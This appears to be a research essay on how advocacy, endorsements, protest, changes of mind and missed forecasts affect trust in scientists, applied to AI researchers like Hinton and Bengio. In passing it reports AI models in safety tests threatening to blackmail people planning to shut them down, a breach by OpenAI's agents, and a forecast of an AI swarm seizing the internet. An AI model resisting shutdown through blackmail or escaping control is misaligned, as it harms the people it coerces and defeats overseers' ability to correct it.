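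In *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021) asked people more directly what they thought of scientists who take sides. About 900 people in the United States and Germany took part, according to a Scientific American article by one of the researchers. According to van Sebille and colleagues, 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans wanted climate scientists to advocate specific climate policies. Respondents considered a hypothetical scientist who did so less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more inclined to act in society's interest. Advocacy could still harm a scientist who depends on being thought impartial, such as an adviser to both parties, in a way that an overall credibility score would not show.

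Van Sebille's own garden-tile experiment, in which the advocating professor scored slightly higher, is weaker evidence for advocacy than its headline result suggests. The team analysed answers from 996 people, after dropping six who admitted not reading the text. Advocacy had a reliable effect only when the researchers pooled readers who saw a chart with those who saw a photograph. The reported statistics imply a gain of roughly 0.16 points on the seven-point scale. Advocacy raised the professor's score among people who worried about climate change but lowered it among those who did not.

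The appeal was aimed at people with mostly tiled gardens. Among these readers, those who had read the neutral text felt slightly more called to act than those who had read the appeal, though the difference could easily be chance.

### Party politics and protest

A scientist who endorses a candidate goes further than one who calls for a policy, by revealing a preference about who should govern as well as what government should do. The other candidate's supporters may feel that the scientist has joined their opponents. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Floyd Zhang, 2023) tested how learning of the endorsement affected readers.

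In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults. Half read a summary of *Nature*'s endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, and the others read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge rose by only 0.11, and their view of its impartiality did not reliably change. In an electorate split evenly between Trump and Biden supporters, average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations.

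Zhang also measured behaviour by offering participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, while the Delta variant was spreading through the country. Among Trump supporters who hadn't been told about the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article. Being told about it reduced that share by 14 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on participants' opinions of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic.

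The endorsement also reduced Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. These drops were between a seventh and a quarter as large as those for the journal. Zhang cautions that this may not hold for less famous journals, since many people see *Nature* as representing science itself. He questioned participants only once, immediately after they read the text, so the losses may have faded later.

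Milder political signals also reduce credibility. In another online experiment, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated invented academics whose social media posts leaned left, leaned right or stayed neutral. They found the neutral academics most credible. The more strongly an academic's posts leaned in either direction, the less credible they found the academic and the research, especially if they held the opposite views.

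Protest is a harder case, because protesters may demand a policy without supporting a party. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) showed 2,856 American adults a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions the protesters marched legally, and in others they broke the law and were arrested. Some versions mentioned no scientist, some said that an environmental scientist called Dr Alex Fraser endorsed the protest, and others said that he joined it.

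Trust in environmental scientists was much the same whichever version people had read. The data were about 38 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, which is strong evidence of no effect. For trust in Fraser himself the ratio was less than 2, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether joining the protest helped or hurt him. Fraser's involvement didn't turn readers against drilling, win sympathy for the protesters or increase donations to climate groups. Many readers may have paid him little attention, since only 29% of those who read about him mentioned a scientist endorsing or joining the protest when they described the story.

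Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They point out that Dablander's team compared a version of Fraser who supported the protest with one who joined it, but never showed readers a version who did neither.

Thürmer's team ran two experiments in which each American participant read about one activist scientist and one non-activist. In the first, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist spoke to the media. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed equally with both scientists' comments. In the second, with 636 participants, police had arrested the activist for trying to block a goods train. Participants rated the activist's expertise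 at 5.42, against 6.24 for a scientist who taught and did research. They also trusted the activist's whole field less (5.13 against 5.52) and expressed less intention to act on climate themselves after reading about the activist.

These gaps probably overstate how much activism harms a scientist's credibility. The non-activist in the first experiment self-identified as "a neutral expert", and the one in the second openly answered students' questions with evidence-based information. Readers may have rewarded those qualities as well as penalised the protest. They also saw the two scientists one after the other, which invited a comparison that few people make in ordinary life. Even so, the difference in perceived expertise after the arrest is too large to dismiss, and it was larger among participants on the right and those with little trust in science.

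Other research has found benefits. In an experiment by Friedman that both teams discuss, college students worried more about climate change after reading about a scientist's arrest at a protest. That fits the idea that people take a warning more seriously when the speaker has suffered for giving it. However, the students were mostly left-leaning, and Dablander and colleagues found no comparable effect on support for policy in their larger and more varied sample. They also cite a comparison of several countries by Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald, in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some countries and lowered it in none.

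### Why some calls cost more than others

Listeners ask themselves why a scientist is speaking. Beall and colleagues had participants judge six possible motives for Dr Wilson's article. On all four topics, people found him more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and less credible if they thought he wanted to promote himself. People who thought he was trying to persuade them didn't find him less credible, and on flu and climate change they found him slightly more credible.

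Perceived motives help explain why Wilson lost credibility when he called for a vaccine mandate. The call lowered readers' belief that he wanted to serve the public by 0.37 points, and each point of that belief was associated with 0.41 points of credibility. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.15, or two-fifths of the total fall of 0.38. This calculation assumes that readers' view of his motives changed first and then affected his credibility. Readers who hated the proposal could equally have lowered their ratings of his motives and honesty at the same time, and Beall's team could not randomly assign beliefs about his motives.

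A scientist's credibility must therefore depend heavily on what people already think of the policy. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with about 490 Americans, on bisphenol A, a plastics chemical whose safety scientists dispute. In one, a fictional scientist recommended either stronger or weaker regulation, and readers rated him 1.24 points higher on a seven-point scale when he recommended stronger regulation. The sample was younger and more liberal than the US population, which probably widened the gap, but the result shows that calling for stricter rules can make a scientist more credible than calling for looser ones.

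What people expect of scientists also affects trust. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some participants to believe that climate scientists mainly aim to inform people and others to believe that they aim to persuade. Participants trusted a message more when it matched the aim they expected, which suggests that advocacy reduces trust when people don't expect it.

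Zhang's results also support this. Before showing anyone the endorsement, he asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure of it. The second group learned little about the journal from the endorsement. Repeated endorsements could still be harmful, because people who expect them may have already lowered their trust.

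Scientists who stay silent about policy may still not seem neutral. Beall and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when he had only reported findings. Scientists can also discuss policy without pushing one answer. Messling and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust scientists more when they present policies as options rather than imperatives, a role Pielke called the Honest Broker.

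Some philosophers recommend instead that scientists state their values openly so that listeners can allow for them. Elliott's team tested this by having the scientist say he prioritized economic growth, say he prioritized public health, or mention no values. In the experiment where he only interpreted the evidence, naming public health lowered trust in him by 0.46 points and naming growth lowered it by 0.89. When he recommended a policy, naming growth lowered trust by 1.05 points, but naming public health made no reliable difference. No group of readers trusted him more for stating his values, including readers who shared them.

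Reaching a conclusion that went against his apparent interests only partly protected the scientist's credibility. When he favoured growth but concluded that the chemical was harmful, readers who also favoured growth did not rate him lower for mentioning his values. Readers who put public health first did, even though they might have welcomed his conclusion. The groups were small, between 67 and 171 people, so these differences between readers need to be replicated.

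Listeners also check whether scientists follow their own advice. Van Sebille and colleagues cite work by Attari and others in which a climate scientist with a large carbon footprint lost much of their credibility and support for the policies they proposed. Van Sebille's professor was less open to that criticism because he had torn up his own tiles.

### How large the effects are

The teams used different scales, so the figures below are in standard deviations, converted where necessary from the published results. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

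| What the scientist or journal did | Compared with | Effect on the speaker | Effect on the wider group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed solar rebates or weather alerts | Describing the danger | +0.2 | Not reported | Beall and colleagues |
| Told everyone to remove garden tiles | A neutral text | +0.2 | Not measured | van Sebille and colleagues |
| Proposed compulsory flu shots | Describing the danger | −0.3 | Not reported | Beall and colleagues |
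| Went to rallies and wrote to politicians | Speaking to the media | −0.15 for competence | Not measured | Thürmer and colleagues |
| Tried to block a train and was arrested | Teaching and research | −0.6 for expertise | −0.25 | Thürmer and colleagues |
| Endorsed Biden | Announcing a new design | −0.6 to −0.9 among Trump supporters | −0.1 to −0.2 among Trump supporters | Zhang |

Ordinary policy advocacy has only small effects on scientists' credibility, in either direction. Breaking the law or backing a candidate reduces it much more, though the loss from backing a candidate is almost entirely among people on one political side. No AI statement described so far resembles either act. The superintelligence statement was far from a party endorsement, since Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed it.

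*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on scientists who campaign on climate and the environment. According to Lancaster University's summary, *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, the review found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens credibility, public trust or support for climate action. The effects that do appear tend to be modest, and they depend on the kind of advocacy, the audience, the issue and the political setting.

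That verdict is fair, but a lack of consistent effects across very different acts could still mean that some reliably reduce credibility and others reliably increase it. Finnerty's team wrote a narrative review, which describes studies without pooling their numbers into one estimate. Its six authors include Cologna, Dablander, Sachisthal and Messling, who were therefore partly assessing their own work. They know the field well, but a reader might want a second opinion from someone with less invested in it.

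The review also covers support for climate action, which matters more than credibility to anyone trying to change a law. The professor in Van Sebille's experiment gained credibility but did not move participants to act, and the protester in Dablander's did not change participants' views on drilling. Scientists risk less credibility by calling for a policy than many of them suppose, but on this evidence they also win less support. The experiments may understate both the risk to credibility and the gain in support, since they tested only one or two brief messages from an unknown scientist.

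### Three demands about AI

None of these experiments featured an AI researcher, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Three common demands differ in how much they would constrain people: independent testing of AI models, a government licence for companies to release them, and a halt to developing stronger models.

Independent testing is most like the weather alerts, because it requires nothing of the listener and is meant to provide more information about a danger. It also falls within an AI researcher's expertise, since designing tests is part of the job. An academic who calls for it should lose no credibility, and might gain about as much as Dr Wilson did from his milder proposals. The main exception is a researcher whose own organisation would do the testing. Listeners who learn this have a reason to suspect personal gain, the motive that lowered Wilson's credibility on every topic.

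A requirement to get a licence before release is binding, but it applies to only a small number of companies. The closest comparison is the limit on coastal development. Calling for that limit raised Wilson's credibility, although readers thought it fairly controversial. Elliott's results on the plastic chemical are also encouraging for anyone who wants stricter rules on a suspected hazard. A scientist who called for licences would probably lose some credibility among people who dislike regulation in general.

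When scientists call for a licence, it also matters more who they are. The demand looks like ordinary caution from a professor, but a researcher at a leading AI company would face more suspicion of self-interest. The rule would most directly affect independent developers who release their models for free, and they may react to it much as Beall's readers reacted to compulsory flu shots.

Calling for a halt to AI development carries the greatest risk to a scientist's credibility. Like the call for nuclear plants, it offers a specific and contested answer to a problem that many people accept is real. It also goes well beyond a computer scientist's expertise. But a halt would leave people with the AI tools they already use, so it would intrude on them less than a compulsory flu shot. A reasonable guess is that an academic would lose about a quarter of a standard deviation in credibility, similar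 to Wilson's loss over the flu shots, though the true loss could be larger or smaller.

The average might also hide opposite reactions within the audience. Suppose half the audience favours a halt and rates the speaker 0.2 standard deviations higher for demanding one, while the other half opposes it and rates the speaker 0.4 lower. The average rating falls by only 0.1, which is probably too small to detect in an experiment with a few hundred people, although the two halves' ratings have moved 0.6 apart. On AI, unlike on climate, such a division would not yet follow party lines closely.

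How much credibility scientists lose could depend on whether they still build AI and whether they are already known for their warnings. A researcher who demands a halt while still training new models is open to the charge of hypocrisy, as Attari's climate scientist was. Hinton avoids that charge because he has left the industry. He has also been giving warnings since 2023, so a demand from him surprises few people who follow the subject, but the same demand from a little-known engineer might shock them.

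Wording could also affect credibility. If the research on Honest Brokers applies here, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who asked only for the means to slow down, risked less credibility than people who demand an immediate stop. But a legislator who wants a halt can't cite the signatories as supporting one.

A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups and show each group the same AI researcher, either giving a warning alone or adding one of the three demands. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group, or 1,600 in all. Half of each group would also read a reply from an AI company, because a real demand for a halt would receive one. Detecting how much the reply changes the effect would take several times as many people.

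## What happens to trust when a scientist changes their mind?

Hinton and Bengio spent decades making neural networks work, and in 2023 both began warning the public about where the technology might lead. A listener may see this as a good scientist following the evidence, or may decide that someone who misjudged his own field for so long could be misjudging it again. It also matters what the scientist revised. People can change their minds about how soon a harm might come without changing their minds about how likely it is, and they can change their preferred remedy or their tone without revising either estimate.

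### Hinton's revisions

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. One reason he gave in interviews that month was that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many identical copies can instantly share whatever one of them learns. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* (2026) quotes him as saying in 2025 that "10 years ago I didn't believe we'd get here". He revised his view in the same direction in Toronto, when he said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

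His estimate of the risk has changed much less. In December 2024, a BBC radio presenter asked whether he had changed his earlier estimate of a one-in-ten chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He said he hadn't really, and put the chance at 10% to 20%. The Guardian reported in its headline that he had shortened the odds. The very wide range he gave Australian radio in September 2026 includes both estimates.

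He has changed his mind most about the remedy. In May 2023 he thought a halt unworkable because China would carry on if America stopped. In August 2025 he sounded more hopeful, telling a conference in Las Vegas that people might live safely alongside superintelligence if they could build it to care for them as a mother cares for a baby. Two months later he signed the call for a prohibition. In September 2026, Wood reports, he said it would be foolish to build such systems until someone knows how to control them, and that the task was to ensure that a superintelligent system never wants to cause harm. He was still relying on the idea behind his Las Vegas speech. He also cited newer evidence that AI models in safety tests had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off.

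In November 2026 he said that humanity might have been better off never developing AI, but that there was still time. He had already told The New York Times in 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work, so his tone may have darkened less than the later remark suggests.

### Bengio's revisions

Bengio, who had already signed the pause letter, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a new form of advanced AI "designed to be trustworthy and safe". In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had grown by a big margin over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution.

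Eight months later, The Korea Times quoted him in an AFP story with an alarming headline, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In the quoted sentence, Bengio was describing what the companies themselves were saying, that AI was advancing too quickly and "we're losing control". He clearly thought they had good grounds, and pointed to the July breach by OpenAI's agents. But he didn't present this as a change of mind, saying that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time". He called the destruction of humanity "an extreme", asked for treaties like those on nuclear weapons, and said he was still optimistic that the world could move closer to democratic values.

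His hope in January about a method that might make AI safe is compatible with his alarm in September about what companies were building in the meantime.

| | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | From 30 to 50 years away or more (before 2023) to closer than he ever believed (2026) | From decades or centuries away to a few years or decades (2023) |
| Odds | 10%, then 10% to 20% (2024), then no single figure (2026) | No clear change |
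| Remedy | From doubting that a halt could work (2023) to signing a call for a prohibition (2025) | Six-month pause (2023), safer kind of AI and a prohibition (2025), treaties (2026) |
| Tone | Regretful since 2023, more hopeful in August 2025 | Alarmed in 2023, more hopeful in January 2026, urgent in September 2026 |

### Does a convert persuade?

Campaigners like to use converts as speakers, and some old experiments support this choice. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1973 study by Dutton in which speakers who had abandoned their organisation's position seemed more trustworthy, and changed more minds, than speakers who repeated it. In another study, people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drink.

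Lyons and colleagues tested messages from Mark Lynas, an environmental writer and activist who had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops before announcing in a 2013 speech that he now supported them. In spring 2017, 727 American adults each watched one of three videos cut from the speech. In the first, 90 seconds long, he listed the benefits of GM crops. In the second, about as long, he listed his old objections, called them myths and gave his new beliefs. The third, just over three minutes long, added that he had changed his mind after noticing that he accepted the science on climate change but rejected it on crops, and then reading the research.

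Both conversion videos raised viewers' ratings of his arguments by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, or just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither reliably changed ratings of his credibility, which rose by 0.02 points with the short version and 0.13 with the long one. Viewers were also no more likely to think he had gathered new information or thought carefully. The long version included almost two extra minutes on how he changed his mind, which had no measurable additional effect.

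On this evidence, it was the argument that persuaded people. But the experiment can't show that the conversion was needed to make the argument seem strong. When Lynas described his former beliefs, he also stated and answered the main objections to GM crops, and earlier research has found that such messages persuade better than one-sided ones. A speaker who had always supported GM crops could do the same, but Lyons and colleagues didn't include one for comparison.

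Other details weaken the result. Of the viewers who saw the video without a conversion, 54% still said that Lynas had changed his mind, compared with about 92% of those who saw him describe it. Many people in both groups therefore thought they were watching a convert. The effect on opinion was also modest. Lyons and colleagues calculate that stronger-seeming arguments moved attitudes towards GM food by 0.15 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75. In the short conversion video, a separate effect of −0.06 partly offset this, leaving about 0.09, or an eighth of a standard deviation. With around 240 people per video, an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero.

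Hinton's change of mind differs from Lynas's in ways that could affect how people respond. Lynas became less worried about genetic modification and moved towards what most scientists in the field already thought, whereas Hinton became more worried about AI, on a question that scientists have not settled. Only 8% of Lyons' participants said they knew a lot about genetic modification, and fewer than one in five thought the issue very important. People who care more about a subject may be harder to persuade, or quicker to resent someone who has changed sides.

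### When the guidance changes

Scientists had to revise their advice publicly during the COVID-19 pandemic, which let researchers measure how people responded. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) had 300 Canadians and Americans read four short passages on masks, distancing and how the virus spreads. Half read versions that stressed how the advice had changed, and the others read versions that made it sound consistent. On a seven-point scale, those reminded of the changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness. The Canadians among them were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app.

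A larger study of 1,399 Americans found nearly the same losses for public health authorities, about 0.4 points each, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Dr Wilson lost a similar amount by calling for compulsory flu shots. But some participants had first read a 98-word explanation that scientists keep finding better evidence, so officials who always follow the best evidence will end up changing their advice. Among them, reminders of change did no detectable harm.

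Among participants who then read that the advice had stayed the same, those who had seen the warning rated the authorities' expertise lower, at 5.01 against 5.30 for those who had not. Gretton and colleagues suspect that the explanation worked partly because it came from researchers, and that it might sound like an excuse if it came from the official about to change the advice. They had no neutral group, so part of the gap may come from people liking consistency more than usual.

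Every change tested in the study was towards greater caution, as Hinton's and Bengio's were in 2023. The study is therefore a closer match for the AI warnings than the Lynas experiment, although it concerned institutions instead of a named person.

The best-known research on revised projections is less precise about the damage to trust. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) report five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, run in May and June 2020. One dealt with reversals caused by new findings and ways of framing them, according to Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*. Kreps and Kriner cautiously conclude that playing down uncertainty can win support at first, but that later reversals may reduce the gain or even lower trust in science.

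News coverage of this work most often repeats two percentages, neither of which measures the effect of a scientist revising a forecast. Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020) reports that support for using the models to guide policy fell by 13% when people read criticism of them by Andrew Cuomo, then the Democratic governor of New York, and rose by 21% when they read about the worst possible outcomes. Kriner told Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, that catastrophic messages might do harm in the long run "as new data challenges old understandings", but he inferred this from separate experiments. None of them showed the same people an alarming projection and then, weeks later, its correction.

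### Does it help to admit doubt beforehand?

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns came closer to testing a forecast and its correction in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. On 22 December 2020, they asked 2,165 people in Britain to imagine being offered a COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or of the risk of serious side effects. Others saw the same estimate with a range around it, and some of this second group also read why nobody could be exact. Later in the questionnaire, participants learned that the vaccine had turned out worse than estimated, but just within the range.

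At first, people who had seen a range were as willing to be vaccinated as those who had seen one number. The only initial harm was among people who also read why the safety figure was uncertain, who rated the vaccine's safety 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to take the vaccine than those who had not. The safety results were in the same direction but just short of statistical significance. The range mostly failed to protect people's opinion of the vaccine itself. Stedtnitz and colleagues didn't ask about trust in the scientists, so their suggestion that a range protects a speaker's reputation remains conjecture.

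Stedtnitz and colleagues also cite experiments by van der Bles and others in which describing uncertainty in words lowered trust in both the figures and their source, while a numerical range did not. In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested four ways of describing uncertainty with 2,247 Americans, on the topics of climate change, GM food labels and dangerous machinery. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, none of them changed people's belief in the claims or what they intended to do.

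This is encouraging for AI researchers who want to be candid, but they have a harder job than a vaccine maker. The vaccine's range came from trial data and was narrow enough to be useful. Hinton's range of more than 1% and less than 99% is so wide that almost nothing could surprise him, and it gives listeners very little to act on.

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 Americans. In three of them, participants read an article about an invented scientist who was either willing or unwilling to admit the limits of her knowledge (in one of these studies, some participants read about a man instead). Participants rated the humble scientist between 0.8 and 1.1 points out of seven more trustworthy, a difference of about one standard deviation. In a study on plant-rich diets, 36% of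 those who read about the humble scientist asked for more information, compared with 21% of those who read about the scientist who wouldn't admit her limits.

Those are some of the largest effects in this field, but much of the gap came from dislike of arrogance. The humble scientist scored 0.26 points higher than a neutrally described one in one study, a difference that chance could explain, and 0.48 points higher in another. People seem to assume that scientists are fairly humble until something suggests otherwise.

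In the last study, 679 people read interviews in which a scientist discussed the benefits of taking a break from social media. In one version, the scientist showed personal humility, for example by admitting that the original predictions had been wrong. Trust was no higher than for a neutral interview (6.17 against 6.05), but belief in the research didn't suffer either. Admitting weaknesses in the results lowered that belief by half a point, or about half a standard deviation. Scientists can apparently admit past mistakes without making people doubt their current findings, but admitting that those findings may be wrong does create doubt, which may well be justified.

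### Honest updating or unreliability?

A scientist who reverses their position must have been wrong at least once. Whether listeners hold that against them should depend on how the change came about, and the experiments provide some evidence on this.

Giving reasons for a change of mind has had mixed results. Lynas' account of his conversion did not raise his credibility, while Gretton's 98-word explanation of why scientists change their advice removed the whole penalty. Timing may explain the difference, because Gretton's readers saw the explanation before they heard that the advice had changed. Lynas may also have had no lost credibility to restore.

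A change of mind ought to be more convincing when it rests on new evidence than when it rests on reasoning alone. Lyons and colleagues cite work by Reich and Tormala, who proposed that people who contradict their own earlier view are more persuasive when listeners attribute the change to new information or further thought. Bengio could point to a security breach that OpenAI had disclosed. Hinton's argument in 2023 that digital minds might learn better than brains was harder for an outsider to judge, and it relied partly on a fact he had known for years, that computers can copy files. A sceptic could fairly ask why he drew the conclusion only in 2023. He answered that the systems had become much more capable than he expected, and anyone who used them could at least check how capable they were.

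A change of mind is also easier to read charitably when the scientist had earlier admitted doubt, because someone who said "30 to 50 years, but I could be badly wrong" has less to retract than someone who was sure. But most people first heard of Hinton when he announced his change of mind, so they knew of no earlier forecast to compare it with.

Taking a position against one's own interest should also increase trust, but the evidence for this is limited. Lynas broke with the movement he had helped to lead and gained no measurable credibility by doing so. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism of the COVID-19 models influenced people when it came from Democrats, who were expected to defend the models, but not when it came from Republicans. Yet support for the models from Republican governors had no effect, even though it was also unexpected.

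Hinton gave up a post at Google. Bengio's position is more complicated, because the day after his September interview, the governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million (US$216 million). The money pays for research, and his warnings began more than two years before LawZero existed. Still, a suspicious listener will notice that a more frightening problem makes his proposed solution more valuable.

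The size of the changes is another check on speakers who give probabilities. If a forecaster starts at a probability *p* and uses each new piece of evidence correctly until the question is settled, the squares of all the changes add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). For a starting probability of 10%, that is 0.09. Moving from 10% to 50% and back gives 0.32, more than three times the average, which suggests overreaction to the news. It isn't proof, because a forecaster can honestly exceed the average, especially if the unlikely event happens. Hinton's shift from 10% to at most 20% gives at most 0.01. By this measure his probability has been steady, though his predicted dates changed a lot.

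### Repeated swings by a famous expert

All these experiments involve a single change, so they don't show what happens when the same expert sounds alarmed, then hopeful, then alarmed again, as Bengio may seem to have done. Listeners might come to expect the changes and react less to them. Trump supporters who already expected *Nature* to endorse a candidate lost less trust when they learned that it had. Or each change might lead listeners to give less weight to the expert's next statement.

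Most of the speakers in these studies were also invented scientists or unnamed officials, not famous people. The closest test with a famous speaker comes from Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, who gave 1,900 Americans an official projection of COVID-19 deaths in early April 2020. They first reminded some participants of President Trump's earlier remarks playing down the virus. Those participants changed their own estimates less in response to the projection and trusted the government less. But Trump is a politician, and most Americans already had firm views about him. As Gretton and colleagues point out, people may also have been reacting to the original remarks, not to the inconsistency between those remarks and the projection.

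Another gap in the evidence is how trust changes when a scientist moves from warning back towards reassurance. If Hinton announced that the danger had passed, listeners might find him especially believable, since he would be giving up the position that made him known to the public. They might also decide that he had been wrong twice. Gretton and colleagues mention a study in which people trusted experts who urged caution slightly more than those who did not, but the difference was not significant, and the experts were disagreeing with one another rather than revising their own views.

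Experiments also show participants the speaker's words, while most people learn of a change of mind through headlines. Someone who saw only a January headline that Bengio was much more optimistic and a September headline that "we're losing control" would reasonably but wrongly conclude that he had reversed himself, and might trust him less as a result.

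## What if a forecast date passes and nothing has happened?

Anyone can see when a forecast date passes, even if the scientist hasn't revised the forecast. Christiano's three-year warning runs to November 2029. Amodei's window for a swarm that might seize the internet is earlier, from March to September 2027. If those dates pass and nothing has happened, people may pay less attention to the next warning.

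Disaster researchers call it the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect, when people respond less to warnings after earlier ones came to nothing. Much of the evidence concerns tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of official warnings are false alarms.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas' ratios with their tornado casualties across the country from 1986 to 2004, holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

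Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people soon after 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). People in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms had done less to protect themselves. The team estimated that a share ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

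Yet the respondents didn't seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. These ratings also did not predict what people did. People may learn from experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some unmeasured way. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

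A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states online, and the false-alarm ratio in their county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice the false ones. But the average county ratio was about 88%, and for about 30% of participants every recent warning in their county had been false, so the study had few places with reliable warnings to compare.

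Experiments avoid the problem of differences between counties. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants received advice from a computer and decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. According to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants followed the advice less when the researchers added nine false alarms, so that 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were wrong. The effect was moderate. In *Weathering Climate Change*, an experiment with farmers, participants who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds of a forecasting game and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service.

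Staying silent is also risky for a forecaster. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015) that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less and were less inclined to respond to a hypothetical warning. Both missed tornadoes and false alarms contributed to this distrust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes forecasters who now require stronger evidence before they warn, and so raise fewer false alarms but miss more storms. Simmons saw merit in this change, though his own 2009 estimates suggested that the lives saved through fewer false alarms and the lives lost through more missed storms would roughly cancel out.

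The false-alarm effect is therefore probably real but modest, and it may not appear everywhere. It could be weaker for AI, because the public has heard a handful of prominent warnings over several years, while people in some counties hear many tornado warnings. It could also be stronger, because nobody officially tells people that a tornado warning was false, whereas a scientist's critics will publicise a missed date for years, as they have with the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecasts of famine.

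### Hinton and the radiologists

One of Hinton's forecasts has already passed its date without coming true. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, writes that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself.

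Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists but still does not have enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025 and that their average pay reached $571,000. Reading scans takes only about a third of their time, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. According to Gans, hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025.

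The claim about reading scans has held up better, though the five-year date was wrong. In 2025, most models still looked for a single problem in one kind of image. In September 2026, researchers at Alibaba and a Chinese university hospital published a model that recognises 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that they tested it against 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. On average, it did better than 23 of them, and the three who beat it were all senior. For abdominal scans, Hinton's outer limit of ten years was about right. The test did not cover all of diagnosis, because doctors normally also know the patient's history and laboratory results.

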